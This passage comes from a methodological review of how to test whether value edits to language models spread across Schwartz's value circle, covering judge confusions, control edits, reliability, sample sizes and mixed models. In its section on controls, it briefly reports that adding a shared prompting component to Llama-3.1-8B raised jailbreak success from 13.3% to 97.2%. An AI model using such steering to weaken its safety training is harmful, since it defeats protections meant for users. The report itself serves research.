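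The steering vectors of Abootorabi and colleagues have a similar problem, because each argument produced nearly three training pairs on average. Favouring arguments with a single label lowered the correlation for SAS, the best method in the original Qwen3.5-9B test, from 0.51 to 0.31. For CAA, the best method in Llama-3.1-8B, it fell only from 0.50 to 0.43. Shared arguments probably explain part of the circular arrangement, but the Llama result makes it less likely that they explain all of it.

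### A judge that confuses neighbouring values

If a judge reads concern for all people as kindness to friends, an edit that raises only universalism will appear to raise benevolence too. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) measured such mistakes in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, using 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of the ten values. A text entered the set only if two models agreed on its main value, and two people then labelled every text independently. At least one person agreed with the models' label for 95% of the texts, and both did for 61%.

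Chetvergov and colleagues asked 21 language models to name the three values that best fit each text. They excluded one model from the error analysis because only 58% of its answers were usable. The other 20 put the right value first 68.3% of the time and included it in their top three 89.2% of the time.

The models' wrong answers tended to be close to the right value on the circle. Of the 6,153 wrong first choices, 50.9% were neighbours of the right value and 6.4% were its opposite. To find out what chance would produce, Chetvergov and colleagues shuffled each model's wrong answers, keeping the number of errors for each value and the number of times the model wrongly gave each label. The shuffled answers were neighbours 24.4% of the time and opposites 10.8% of the time. A judge that makes such errors could make spillover appear to fall with distance even if the edit changed only the target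 value.

Many of the mistakes went mainly in one direction:

| Pair of values | First mistaken for second | Second mistaken for first |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism, benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Conformity, security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition, conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |
| Stimulation, hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |

This asymmetry provides a test. If the judge causes the spillover, a universalism edit should appear to raise benevolence about ten times as much as an equally strong benevolence edit raises universalism. The circle predicts equal effects. A researcher can also estimate the judge's error rates and correct for them. With the average rates in this study:

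measured rise in benevolence ≈ 0.82 × true rise in benevolence + 0.30 × true rise in universalism + smaller terms for the other values

With one such equation for each value, the researcher can solve the ten equations for the ten true shifts. The rates have to come from the same judge, because models differ widely. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, for example, mistook universalism for benevolence in 80% of cases. The rates should also come from the same task. Chetvergov and colleagues had models choose among ten value names without definitions, while judges in steering studies often score one value at a time and may make different mistakes.

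People also find some values hard to tell apart, so not every confusion is a fault in the judge. In Chetvergov and colleagues' study, the two human labels for a text matched only 62.4% of the time. In *What values should an agent align with?*, crowd workers rated how easily they could tell pairs of values apart, with 1 meaning indistinguishable. Conformity and tradition scored 1.67, while self-direction and conformity scored 5. But the recurring confusions in Chetvergov and colleagues' study remained when they used only the 611 texts on which both people agreed with the reference label, so ambiguous texts don't explain all of them.

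If the judge confuses neighbouring values, that can't easily explain why scores for opposite values fall. When the judge scores each value separately, mistaking universalism for benevolence raises the benevolence score but doesn't lower the power score. To lower it falsely, the judge would have to count evidence for one value as evidence against its opposite, which is the other error that may have affected the chat-log scores of Koo and colleagues.

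### Models that have read about the theory

Schwartz's theory and questionnaires are freely available online, so a model's training data probably included them. When a prompt says that the model values "power" and defines the term, the model may answer as the theory says a person who values power would. *Neural network embeddings* acknowledges that its models may have memorised the questionnaire, but says this probably matters little because nothing in its prompts revealed that the aim was to reconstruct the values.

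Describing the circle to a model can change its answers. Yeste and Rosso asked Qwen2.5-72B to label the values in sentences, once with definitions only and once with a description of the circle added. The description raised the average number of labels per sentence from 1.07 to 1.50 and made them somewhat more consistent with the circle, while accuracy fell slightly. This was a labelling task, not a value edit, but it shows that a judge shouldn't be given a description of the theory that its scores are meant to test.

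Researchers can edit a model's values without using Schwartz's vocabulary, for instance by training it on examples of someone taking charge of a group. They could also give a model a false version of the theory in which power and benevolence are neighbours. If a power edit then raised benevolence, the model would be following the description rather than a structure of its own. A null result would be harder to interpret, since the model might recognise the description as false.

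### Controls for the edit itself

Any strong change to a model's activations can disturb its answers. A *random-direction control* adds a vector as long as the value vector but pointing in an arbitrary direction. Testing many such vectors shows how much the value scores move, and how well they fit the circle, when the edit has no intended meaning. Matching length alone may not be fair, because a random vector can have less effect than a value vector of the same length, so it is worth also including some random edits strong enough to change the answers by a similar amount. The maps in *Dual Mechanisms* showed that random directions can match the circle better than one would expect.

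Reversing an edit helps to separate its meaning from general disruption. If an edit's shifts are the sum of a value effect and a disturbance that is the same in both directions, then:

- value effect = (shift with the edit − shift with the reversed edit) ÷ 2
- disturbance = (shift with the edit + shift with the reversed edit) ÷ 2

If hedonism rises by 0.4 after a power edit and by 0.2 after the reversed edit, the value effect is 0.1 and the disturbance is 0.3. Floor and ceiling effects can distort this calculation. Reversing the edit also can't rule out that the pattern comes from a kindness axis or from a judge that confuses values, because either effect would reverse with the edit.

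Edits towards traits that aren't values, such as formality or enthusiasm, also address the possibility that prompts for different values share an effect unrelated to those values. *Dual Mechanisms* compared vectors from prompted and unprompted answers and found that prompting added a similar component for all ten values (average similarity 0.476, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical). Adding the average of these components to Llama-3.1-8B raised the success rate of one set of jailbreak attempts, which try to get around a model's safety training, from 13.3% to 97.2%. The shared component therefore seems to increase obedience to instructions in general. Subtracting each value's average shift across all edits removes this component's effect if every edit contains the same amount of it, but not if, for example, a conformity prompt adds more of it than a stimulation prompt.

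A kindness edit is a particularly useful control because the researcher can check whether the power edit's effects on other values are just the reverse of the kindness edit's. If they are, and the stimulation and conformity edits show no circular pattern, there is little reason to prefer the circle as an explanation.

### The true circle against other structures

Controls for the edit don't show whether another arrangement of values would fit the pattern as well as Schwartz's circle. Yeste and Rosso compared Schwartz's circle with two alternatives for a classifier that detects the 19 values in sentences: a randomly ordered circle and a structure based on how often values appeared together in the training data.

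They first changed the training to penalize the classifier more for predicting values far from the correct ones. Using the true circle made little difference to accuracy, and the random circle did just as well. The table gives their main accuracy measure (macro-F1, where higher is better) and the average error in distance around the circle.

| Training method | Accuracy | Distance error |
|---|---|---|
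| No structure | 0.293 | 0.134 |
| Schwartz's circle | 0.296 | 0.131 |
| Random circle | 0.295 | 0.127 |
| Values that appear together | 0.295 | 0.127 |

Without the random circle, the small improvement in distance error might have looked like support for Schwartz.

They then left the classifier alone and adjusted its final choice of labels, a step called decoding, to favour pairs of neighbouring values and discourage pairs of opposites. A score for inconsistency with the circle fell from 0.563 to 0.548 with Schwartz's order but stayed at about 0.563 with either of the other structures. The advantage over both was statistically significant in all five training runs, and accuracy was essentially the same throughout.

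The score uses distances on Schwartz's circle and penalises opposites, so a method that discourages those opposites should do well on it. This makes the result less impressive. Accuracy is a more independent test, and the true order had no clear advantage on it. A comparable test for value edits would fit each structure to some of the edits and compare how well it predicts the shifts from the rest.

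Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, tested predictions in this way. They studied 17 traits, including achievement, empathy, resilience and social cynicism, in Gemma-2B-IT and Llama3-8B-IT. They tested each model with 100 invented roles and with no role, strengthening one of 25 internal features at a time, which produced 2,525 profiles. An algorithm then used the statistical dependencies between traits to draw a *causal graph*, whose arrows show which traits are presumed to influence others.

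For comparison, GPT-4o drew a graph guided by Schwartz's theory. Kang and colleagues tested both graphs on 25 new roles and different questions. When a trait changed, they checked whether the traits that the graph placed downstream of it also changed.

| Model and method | Downstream traits that changed, learned graph | Downstream traits that changed, GPT-4o's graph |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, roles | 69% | 51% |
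| Gemma, internal features | 57% | 43% |
| Llama, roles | 57% | 45% |
| Llama, internal features | 74% | 49% |

The learned graphs predicted side effects better in every case, but they were far from complete, since 46% to 56% of the traits they did not place downstream also changed. Kang and colleagues conclude that the models' value structures differ from those of humans, but the comparison doesn't establish this because GPT-4o's graph contains no human data. The prompt only named Schwartz's theory and requested causal links based on it and common sense. Several of the traits, such as anxiety disorder, aren't among Schwartz's values, and the theory doesn't specify which values cause changes in others.

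The measure also counts a trait as correctly predicted whether it rises or falls, so the results can't show whether opposing values move in opposite directions. The arrows may also be wrong, because the algorithm assumes that no unmeasured factor affects several traits at once. A general shift in kindness would break that assumption, and the algorithm could then show one trait influencing another when the shift had changed both.

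## How many edits and prompts does a reliable conclusion need?

Suppose benevolence falls by 0.7 points after an edit towards power. Another set of questions might have shown a fall of 0.4, and another edit towards power might have left benevolence unchanged. Asking more questions gives a better estimate of this edit's effect, but not of the effects of other power edits. The number of edits and prompts a study needs therefore depends on whether its conclusion is about one edit or about power edits in general.

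### What varies, and what to repeat

| Source of variation | Example | Claims that need it repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Questions about benevolence describe different situations | All |
| Wording | The same question in other words, or with its options swapped | All |
| Sampled answers | The model answers the same question differently on another run | All |
| Judge | Another judge model scores the same answer differently | All that rely on a judge |
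| Making of the edit | Other training examples, another phrasing, another random seed | Claims about a method |
| Target value | The edit raises tradition instead of power | Claims about a method |
| Method | A prompt instead of a steering vector | Claims about value edits in general |
| Model | Llama instead of Qwen | Claims about language models in general |

A researcher who asks one edited model 10,000 questions has tested only one edit. Counting the answers as 10,000 tests of the editing method would be what Hurlbert called pseudoreplication. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) warns against this mistake in research on models' cultural values.

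A study that makes only one edit for each value has a similar problem. If its power edit unexpectedly lowers tradition, the cause could be power itself or a quirk of that edit. *DEPART* (2026), which compares 7 models on about 18 benchmarks in 54 languages, also has only one score for each combination of model, benchmark and language. It leaves the three-way interaction out of its analysis because single scores can't separate that interaction from noise.

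### How noise weakens a correlation

Noise in the shifts makes them fit the circle less well than the true shifts do. The size of the loss depends on reliability:

- reliability = variance of the true shifts ÷ (variance of the true shifts + noise variance)
- observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √reliability

If an edit's true shifts follow a perfect cosine with an amplitude of 0.3 points, then across ten evenly spaced values the shifts have a variance of half the squared amplitude, or 0.045. If each measured shift has a standard error of 0.2, noise adds a variance of 0.04. Reliability is then 0.045/0.085, or 0.53, and the measured shifts correlate with the cosine at only about 0.73. At this reliability, a true correlation of 0.6 would be measured as about 0.44.

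The table assumes that 25 prompts per value give the standard error of 0.2, which is a noise variance of 0.04. Noise variance is inversely proportional to the number of independent prompts. A reliability of 0.9 requires a noise variance of 0.005, so it takes eight times as many prompts, or 200 per value.

| Prompts per value | Standard error of a shift | Reliability | Correlation for a perfect cosine |
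|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 200 | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Leaving out the target, as a test of spillover should, lowers these figures a little. The 0.73 becomes 0.70.

Researchers can estimate reliability from their own data. They split each value's prompts into two random halves, calculate a shift vector from each half and correlate the two vectors, again without the target. If that correlation is *r*, the reliability of the full set of prompts is 2*r*/(1 + *r*), so a correlation of 0.36 implies a reliability of 0.53.

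Dividing an observed correlation by √reliability estimates what the correlation would be without noise. For example, if GPT-4o's shifts had a reliability of 0.5, their average fixed-peak correlation of 0.40 would rise to about 0.57. The correction can badly overshoot when the reliability estimate is noisy, so a study should report both the observed and corrected correlations.

### Twenty questions or a hundred

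Abootorabi and colleagues drew 200 examples for each value and set aside 10% for testing, which left 20 test questions per value. The standard error of a percentage *p* from *n* questions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), so with 20 questions it can be as high as 11 percentage points. A shift is a difference between two percentages, and Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that the standard error of such a difference is usually about the same as that of a single score when both models answer the same questions.

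For a single value, the noise can be as large as the average gain on the targeted value, which was 5.5 to 11.7 points in the base version of Qwen3.5-9B. The average over all 20 targets is much more precise, with a standard error of about 2.5 points if the errors are independent.

Spillover is harder to measure because it is smaller. If it followed a perfect cosine with an amplitude of 5 points, its variance would be 12.5, while the noise variance can be as high as 125. At that maximum, reliability would be 0.09, and the shifts from one edit would correlate with the cosine at only about 0.30. Averaging helps a lot. For all but the largest distance on the circle, Abootorabi and colleagues average 40 cells, which would cut the standard error to 1.8 points if the errors were independent.

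Yang and colleagues use 100 questions per value, so the standard error is at most 5 points. With a standard error of 5 points, a value that doesn't move still has an expected measured leakage of 2 points.

The usual error bars are also too narrow for small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of evaluations and found that 95% intervals based on the usual formula contained the true score only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. If a model chooses the value answer on all 20 questions, the formula gives a standard error of zero. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives Bowyer and colleagues recommend, would run from 84% to 100%. For comparing two sets of answers to the same questions, they recommend a Bayesian method that accounts for the pairing.

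### Prompts that repeat one another

All these calculations count independent prompts, and many prompts aren't independent. The usual correction is the design effect, which Didenko and colleagues take from survey research:

design effect = 1 + correlation within a group × (group size − 1)

Suppose a test has 100 prompts, covering 20 situations in five wordings each, and shifts within the same situation correlate at 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, so the 100 prompts carry about as much information as 33 independent ones. According to *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for such corrections, standard errors that allow for repeated sampling of the same question can be more than three times the uncorrected ones. A standard error three times as large means the study has only a ninth of the independent data it appeared to have.

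New wordings are still useful, especially for questionnaires. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) had five language models rewrite the instructions for several value tests. Scores on a 40-item portrait questionnaire varied across the wordings by 9.3% of their mean, compared with 2.5% for decisions in concrete scenarios. For an average rating of 4 on a six-point scale, 9.3% is 0.37 points, as large as many spillover effects. Using the same wording before and after the edit cancels much of this variation, unless the edit works better with some wordings than with others.

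The order of the options also affects which one a model chooses. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) gave 35 model configurations the same situations in several formats. In a test where models chose between their own earlier answer and a prewritten one, all 18 configurations with enough usable data significantly favoured one position. The most biased configuration chose option A at a rate 16 percentage points away from 50%. Asking each question in both orders removes the average bias.

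Differences between response formats are harder to average out. In 17 configurations, the value profile from a model's ratings had a median rank correlation of 0.73 with the profile from its choices, but only 0.43 with the profile from its free answers. Chetvergov and colleagues treat these figures as exploratory because too many of the free answers had no measurable value content. Still, questionnaire ratings that match Schwartz's circle are weak evidence about what an edited model writes, however many items the questionnaire has.

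### New questions or more answers to the same ones?

Studies seem to disagree about whether having a model answer each question several times is worthwhile. Didenko and colleagues describe an analysis by Žatuchin in which going from one to 20 repeats raised a measure of reliability only from 0.347 to 0.365, but Wang finds large benefits. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models had to differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant when Wang ignored the pairing of their answers, by 8 points with pairing, and by 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaging over repeated answers.

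The two findings are compatible. Part of the noise in a shift comes from which questions the researcher happened to choose, and the rest comes from randomness in the answers:

noise variance = question variance ÷ prompts + answer variance ÷ (prompts × repeats)

Wang compares models on the same questions, so differences in difficulty mostly cancel and much of what remains is randomness in the answers. Testing a value edit also involves such a comparison, which is a reason to expect repeated answers to the same prompt to help. But under the formula, new prompts are always better than repeats for a fixed total number of answers, because repeats reduce only the term for randomness in the answers. *CyclicJudge* (2026) similarly finds that using as many distinct scenarios as possible always reduces the total variance on MT-Bench, a chatbot test.

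Repeated runs are therefore most useful when no more questions are available. Running the PVQ-RR a thousand times would show very precisely how its three items per value shift, but the uncertainty from having only three items would remain.

Setting the temperature to 0 is not a substitute for repeated sampling. At temperature 0, a model that would otherwise choose the kind answer 60% of the time chooses it every time. An edit that raises the 60% to 90% therefore appears to do nothing, while one that raises 45% to 55% appears to change the answer completely. Didenko and colleagues cite a true/false example by Miller in which lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 tripled the variance of the estimated score. Researchers can avoid the problem by using the model's probability for each option, where they can read it.

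### One judge or several?

Judge models add a lot of noise to individual scores. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), 44.7% of the variance in a judge's scores came from inconsistency when it rescored the same item. By that figure, averaging three scores per item would raise reliability from 0.55 to 0.79. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), which compares seven models' scores, only 34.4% of the variance came from differences between the texts, while 33.4% came from some models scoring higher overall than others and 32.2% from disagreements about particular texts.

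A judge's general harshness matters less for value edits, because it cancels when the same judge scores the answers before and after the edit. Disagreements about particular texts don't cancel, but they average out over many answers unless they follow a pattern, such as a judge confusing neighbouring values. Repeated scoring by the same judge wouldn't remove that pattern, so adding two more judges is more useful than getting two more scores from the first.

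*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) quantifies this trade-off for a safety benchmark. Using three judges and three prompt wordings instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Expanding to five wordings and eight repeats cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. Across Messing's safety and political applications, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, so the real ones were two to three times as large. These applications measure scores rather than shifts, so the reductions in error could be smaller for value edits.

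### How much do edits differ?

An edit that works on average can still push many answers the wrong way. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested steering towards 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, with 500 questions for each. Steering made the model less inclined to give the intended answer on about a third of the questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

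We can roughly estimate the number of prompts needed from the one-third figure. If effects vary normally across questions and a third of them are negative, the average effect is 0.43 standard deviations, so about 22 questions are enough to make the average twice its standard error. A spillover effect a third as large needs nine times as many questions, or nearly 200, if it varies as much from question to question.

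Braun and colleagues also made steering vectors in seven ways, for example with instructions, worked examples, or the answer already filled in. The vectors were about equally effective on average, but cosine similarities between those built from the same samples ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Vectors that differ so much could move the target value equally while having different effects on other values, so one vector is poor evidence of how the method behaves in general.

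Drawing new examples from the same source is a weaker form of repetition. Braun and colleagues found that vectors made from 5 to 30 training samples varied widely from one draw to the next, while those made from 200 to 500 were almost identical, with similarities above 0.99. Ten vectors from draws of the larger size would therefore be effectively the same edit. To learn whether a result depends on how they made the edit, researchers should also change the wording, the source of the examples and the way they extract the vector.

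When Abootorabi and colleagues tried new examples, the rank correlation with the circle changed by less than 0.06 in seven of eight cases for the methods based on activation differences, and by 0.10 in the eighth. For the methods trained on output, it changed by up to 0.14. A difference of 0.05 between two methods is therefore too small to interpret, but a correlation of 0.5 is safely different from zero.

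The target value also matters. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, attributes much of the difference in how well behaviours can be steered to how well a single direction in the model's activations represents each one. Steering works better when the differences between positive and negative examples all point roughly the same way. If this is also true of values, results for an easily steered value, such as power in GPT-4o, could make other values seem easier to steer than they are.

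Researchers should also test more than one steering strength. In *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2026), strong steering of article summaries made 13 models invent facts and repeat themselves. Changes in other values at such strengths may just reflect these faults in the text.

### One edit, five edits, ten edits

With ten values, the spillover from one edit must have a correlation above 0.58 with the cosine to pass a one-sided 5% test. If the expected correlation is 0.6 after allowing for measurement noise, the test detects it only slightly more than half the time. A null result from one edit is therefore weak evidence against the circle.

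A longer list of values makes a single edit more informative. With 20 values, 19 shifts remain and the threshold falls to 0.39, so an expected correlation of 0.6 would pass nearly nine times in ten. That estimate is somewhat optimistic, because values such as the two kinds of conformity are so closely related that their shifts aren't independent.

Several edits make a much stronger test than one if they are independent. Suppose a researcher writes five power prompts and benevolence falls after every one. If each prompt were equally likely to raise or lower benevolence, all five would lower it one time in 32 (p = 0.03).

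However, all five shifts are measured from the same baseline. If the prompts have no effect, the researcher has measured benevolence six times, once without a prompt and five times with one. Benevolence appears to fall all five times whenever the baseline is the highest of the six scores. That happens one time in six, so p is 0.17, not 0.03. Measuring the baseline more often than each edited model reduces this problem. The shifts also depend on each other because they share the same questions and the same model, and extra baseline runs can't remove that dependence.

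Edits towards values all around the circle are less vulnerable to an error in the baseline. GPT-4o's ten correlations had a standard deviation of 0.27. With that much variation, a test with six independent edits would detect an average correlation of 0.40 nearly nine times in ten. Detecting an average of 0.20 four times in five would take about 14 edits. Because the edits share questions, the joint shuffle of value names is a safer test than one that treats the edits as independent.

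### One statistical model for edits, values and prompts

A *mixed model* is a regression that estimates several sources of variation at once. For value edits, it could be:

shift = average + slope × cos(distance from target) + edit + value + edit-by-value + prompt + noise

The slope measures how strongly the shifts follow the circle, and it can differ between edits. The edit and value terms serve the same purpose as two-way centring. The edit-by-value term captures effects specific to one pairing of edit and value, such as a power prompt that lowers tradition because it mentions money. The prompt term accounts for the same question appearing under every edit. In the lme4 package for R, the formula is `shift ~ cosine + (1 + cosine | edit) + (1 | value) + (1 | edit:value) + (1 | prompt)`.

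*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) warns that a statistical model with a term for groups of questions but none for individual questions loses most of the benefit of asking every language model the same questions.

Edits, values and prompts are *random effects* here, meaning that the researcher treats them as samples from larger sets and wants to generalise to those sets. Messing treats test items and prompt wordings this way, but treats language models as fixed because researchers usually choose them deliberately. A claim about language models in general would require treating models as a random effect too.

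Messing then projects the error of a planned study by dividing each variance by the number of edits, prompts or judges it averages over. The next table applies this method to the average slope. It assumes that slopes vary between edits with a standard deviation of 0.2 and, as before, that 25 prompts per value give each shift a standard error of 0.2.

| Design | Answers per value | Standard error of the average slope |
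|---|---|---|
| 1 edit, 25 prompts per value | 25 | 0.22 |
| 1 edit, 200 prompts per value | 200 | 0.20 |
| 8 edits, 25 prompts per value | 200 | 0.08 |

Testing one edit on eight times as many prompts barely reduces the standard error, but spreading the same number of answers over eight edits cuts it by almost two thirds, to 0.08. A true average slope of 0.3 would be 1.5 standard errors from zero with one edit and nearly four with eight. If all eight edits use the same 25 prompts, 0.08 is somewhat too low, because the quirks of those prompts affect the results for every edit.

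A mixed model can't rescue a study with one or two edits, because it has to estimate how much edits vary from the edits in the data. Researchers can find out in advance whether their design is large enough by simulating it:

1. Run a pilot with a few edits, prompts and judges, and estimate how much each contributes to the noise.
2. Generate artificial shifts with a circular pattern of the smallest size worth detecting, and add noise of the estimated sizes.
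3. Run the planned test on the artificial data.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a thousand times and count how often the test detects the pattern.
5. Repeat everything with no circular pattern, to check that false alarms stay near 5%.

Replacing the circular pattern with a single axis from kind to unkind would also show how often the test falsely indicates a circle.

### Minimum designs for three claims

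The designs below follow from the calculations in this section and are not an established standard in any field. They assume one answer per prompt, a pattern with an amplitude of 0.3 points, and a standard deviation of one point across single prompts.

| Claim | Edits | Values measured | Prompts per value | Models | Total answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This edit shifts this model's values as the circle predicts | 1 and its reverse | 20 | 200 | 1 | 12,000 |
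| This method does so in this model | 30, three for each of ten targets | 10 | 100 | 1 | 31,000 |
| This method does so in language models generally | 30 per model | 10 | 100 | 8, from different developers | 248,000 |

The totals include answers from the unedited model. Asking every question in both option orders would double them.

For a single edit, 200 prompts give a reliability of about 0.9, and 20 values are enough to detect a true correlation of 0.6 about four times in five. With ten values, the true correlation would have to be about 0.8 to be detected as often. Tests that score each answer only as yes or no need a larger effect. At a starting score of 50%, 200 questions give a reliability of 0.8 if the pattern has an amplitude of 10 percentage points, but only 0.5 if the amplitude is 5 points.

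Each method needs at least two edits per target value, made from different material, to separate the effect of the target from the quirks of one edit. A third edit gives a more reliable estimate of how much edits vary. Comparing two methods fairly also requires setting their strengths so that both move the target by about the same amount.

For a conclusion about language models in general, each developer's models should count as one observation, since they tend to share data and training methods. Didenko and colleagues warn that standard errors based on only a few models are too low. With 11 to 20 models, a test with a 5% threshold gives false alarms 8% to 12% of the time. Counting how many models lean towards the circle's predictions avoids this problem. If each of eight models were equally likely to lean towards or away from those predictions, at least seven would lean towards them only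 3.5% of the time.

Abootorabi and colleagues come close to this standard for the arrangement of steering vectors. With CAA, the arrangement correlated positively with the circle in every model they tested, from five developers, which would happen by chance one time in 32. But they measured spillover in only two models, and two positive results would happen by chance one time in four.

The larger designs are feasible for open models. Chetvergov and colleagues sent 27,944 requests to each of their 35 configurations, 978,040 in all. A pilot should still come first to measure the noise, because the required number of prompts grows with the square of the noise. If scores from single prompts vary by two points instead of one, each value needs four times as many prompts.
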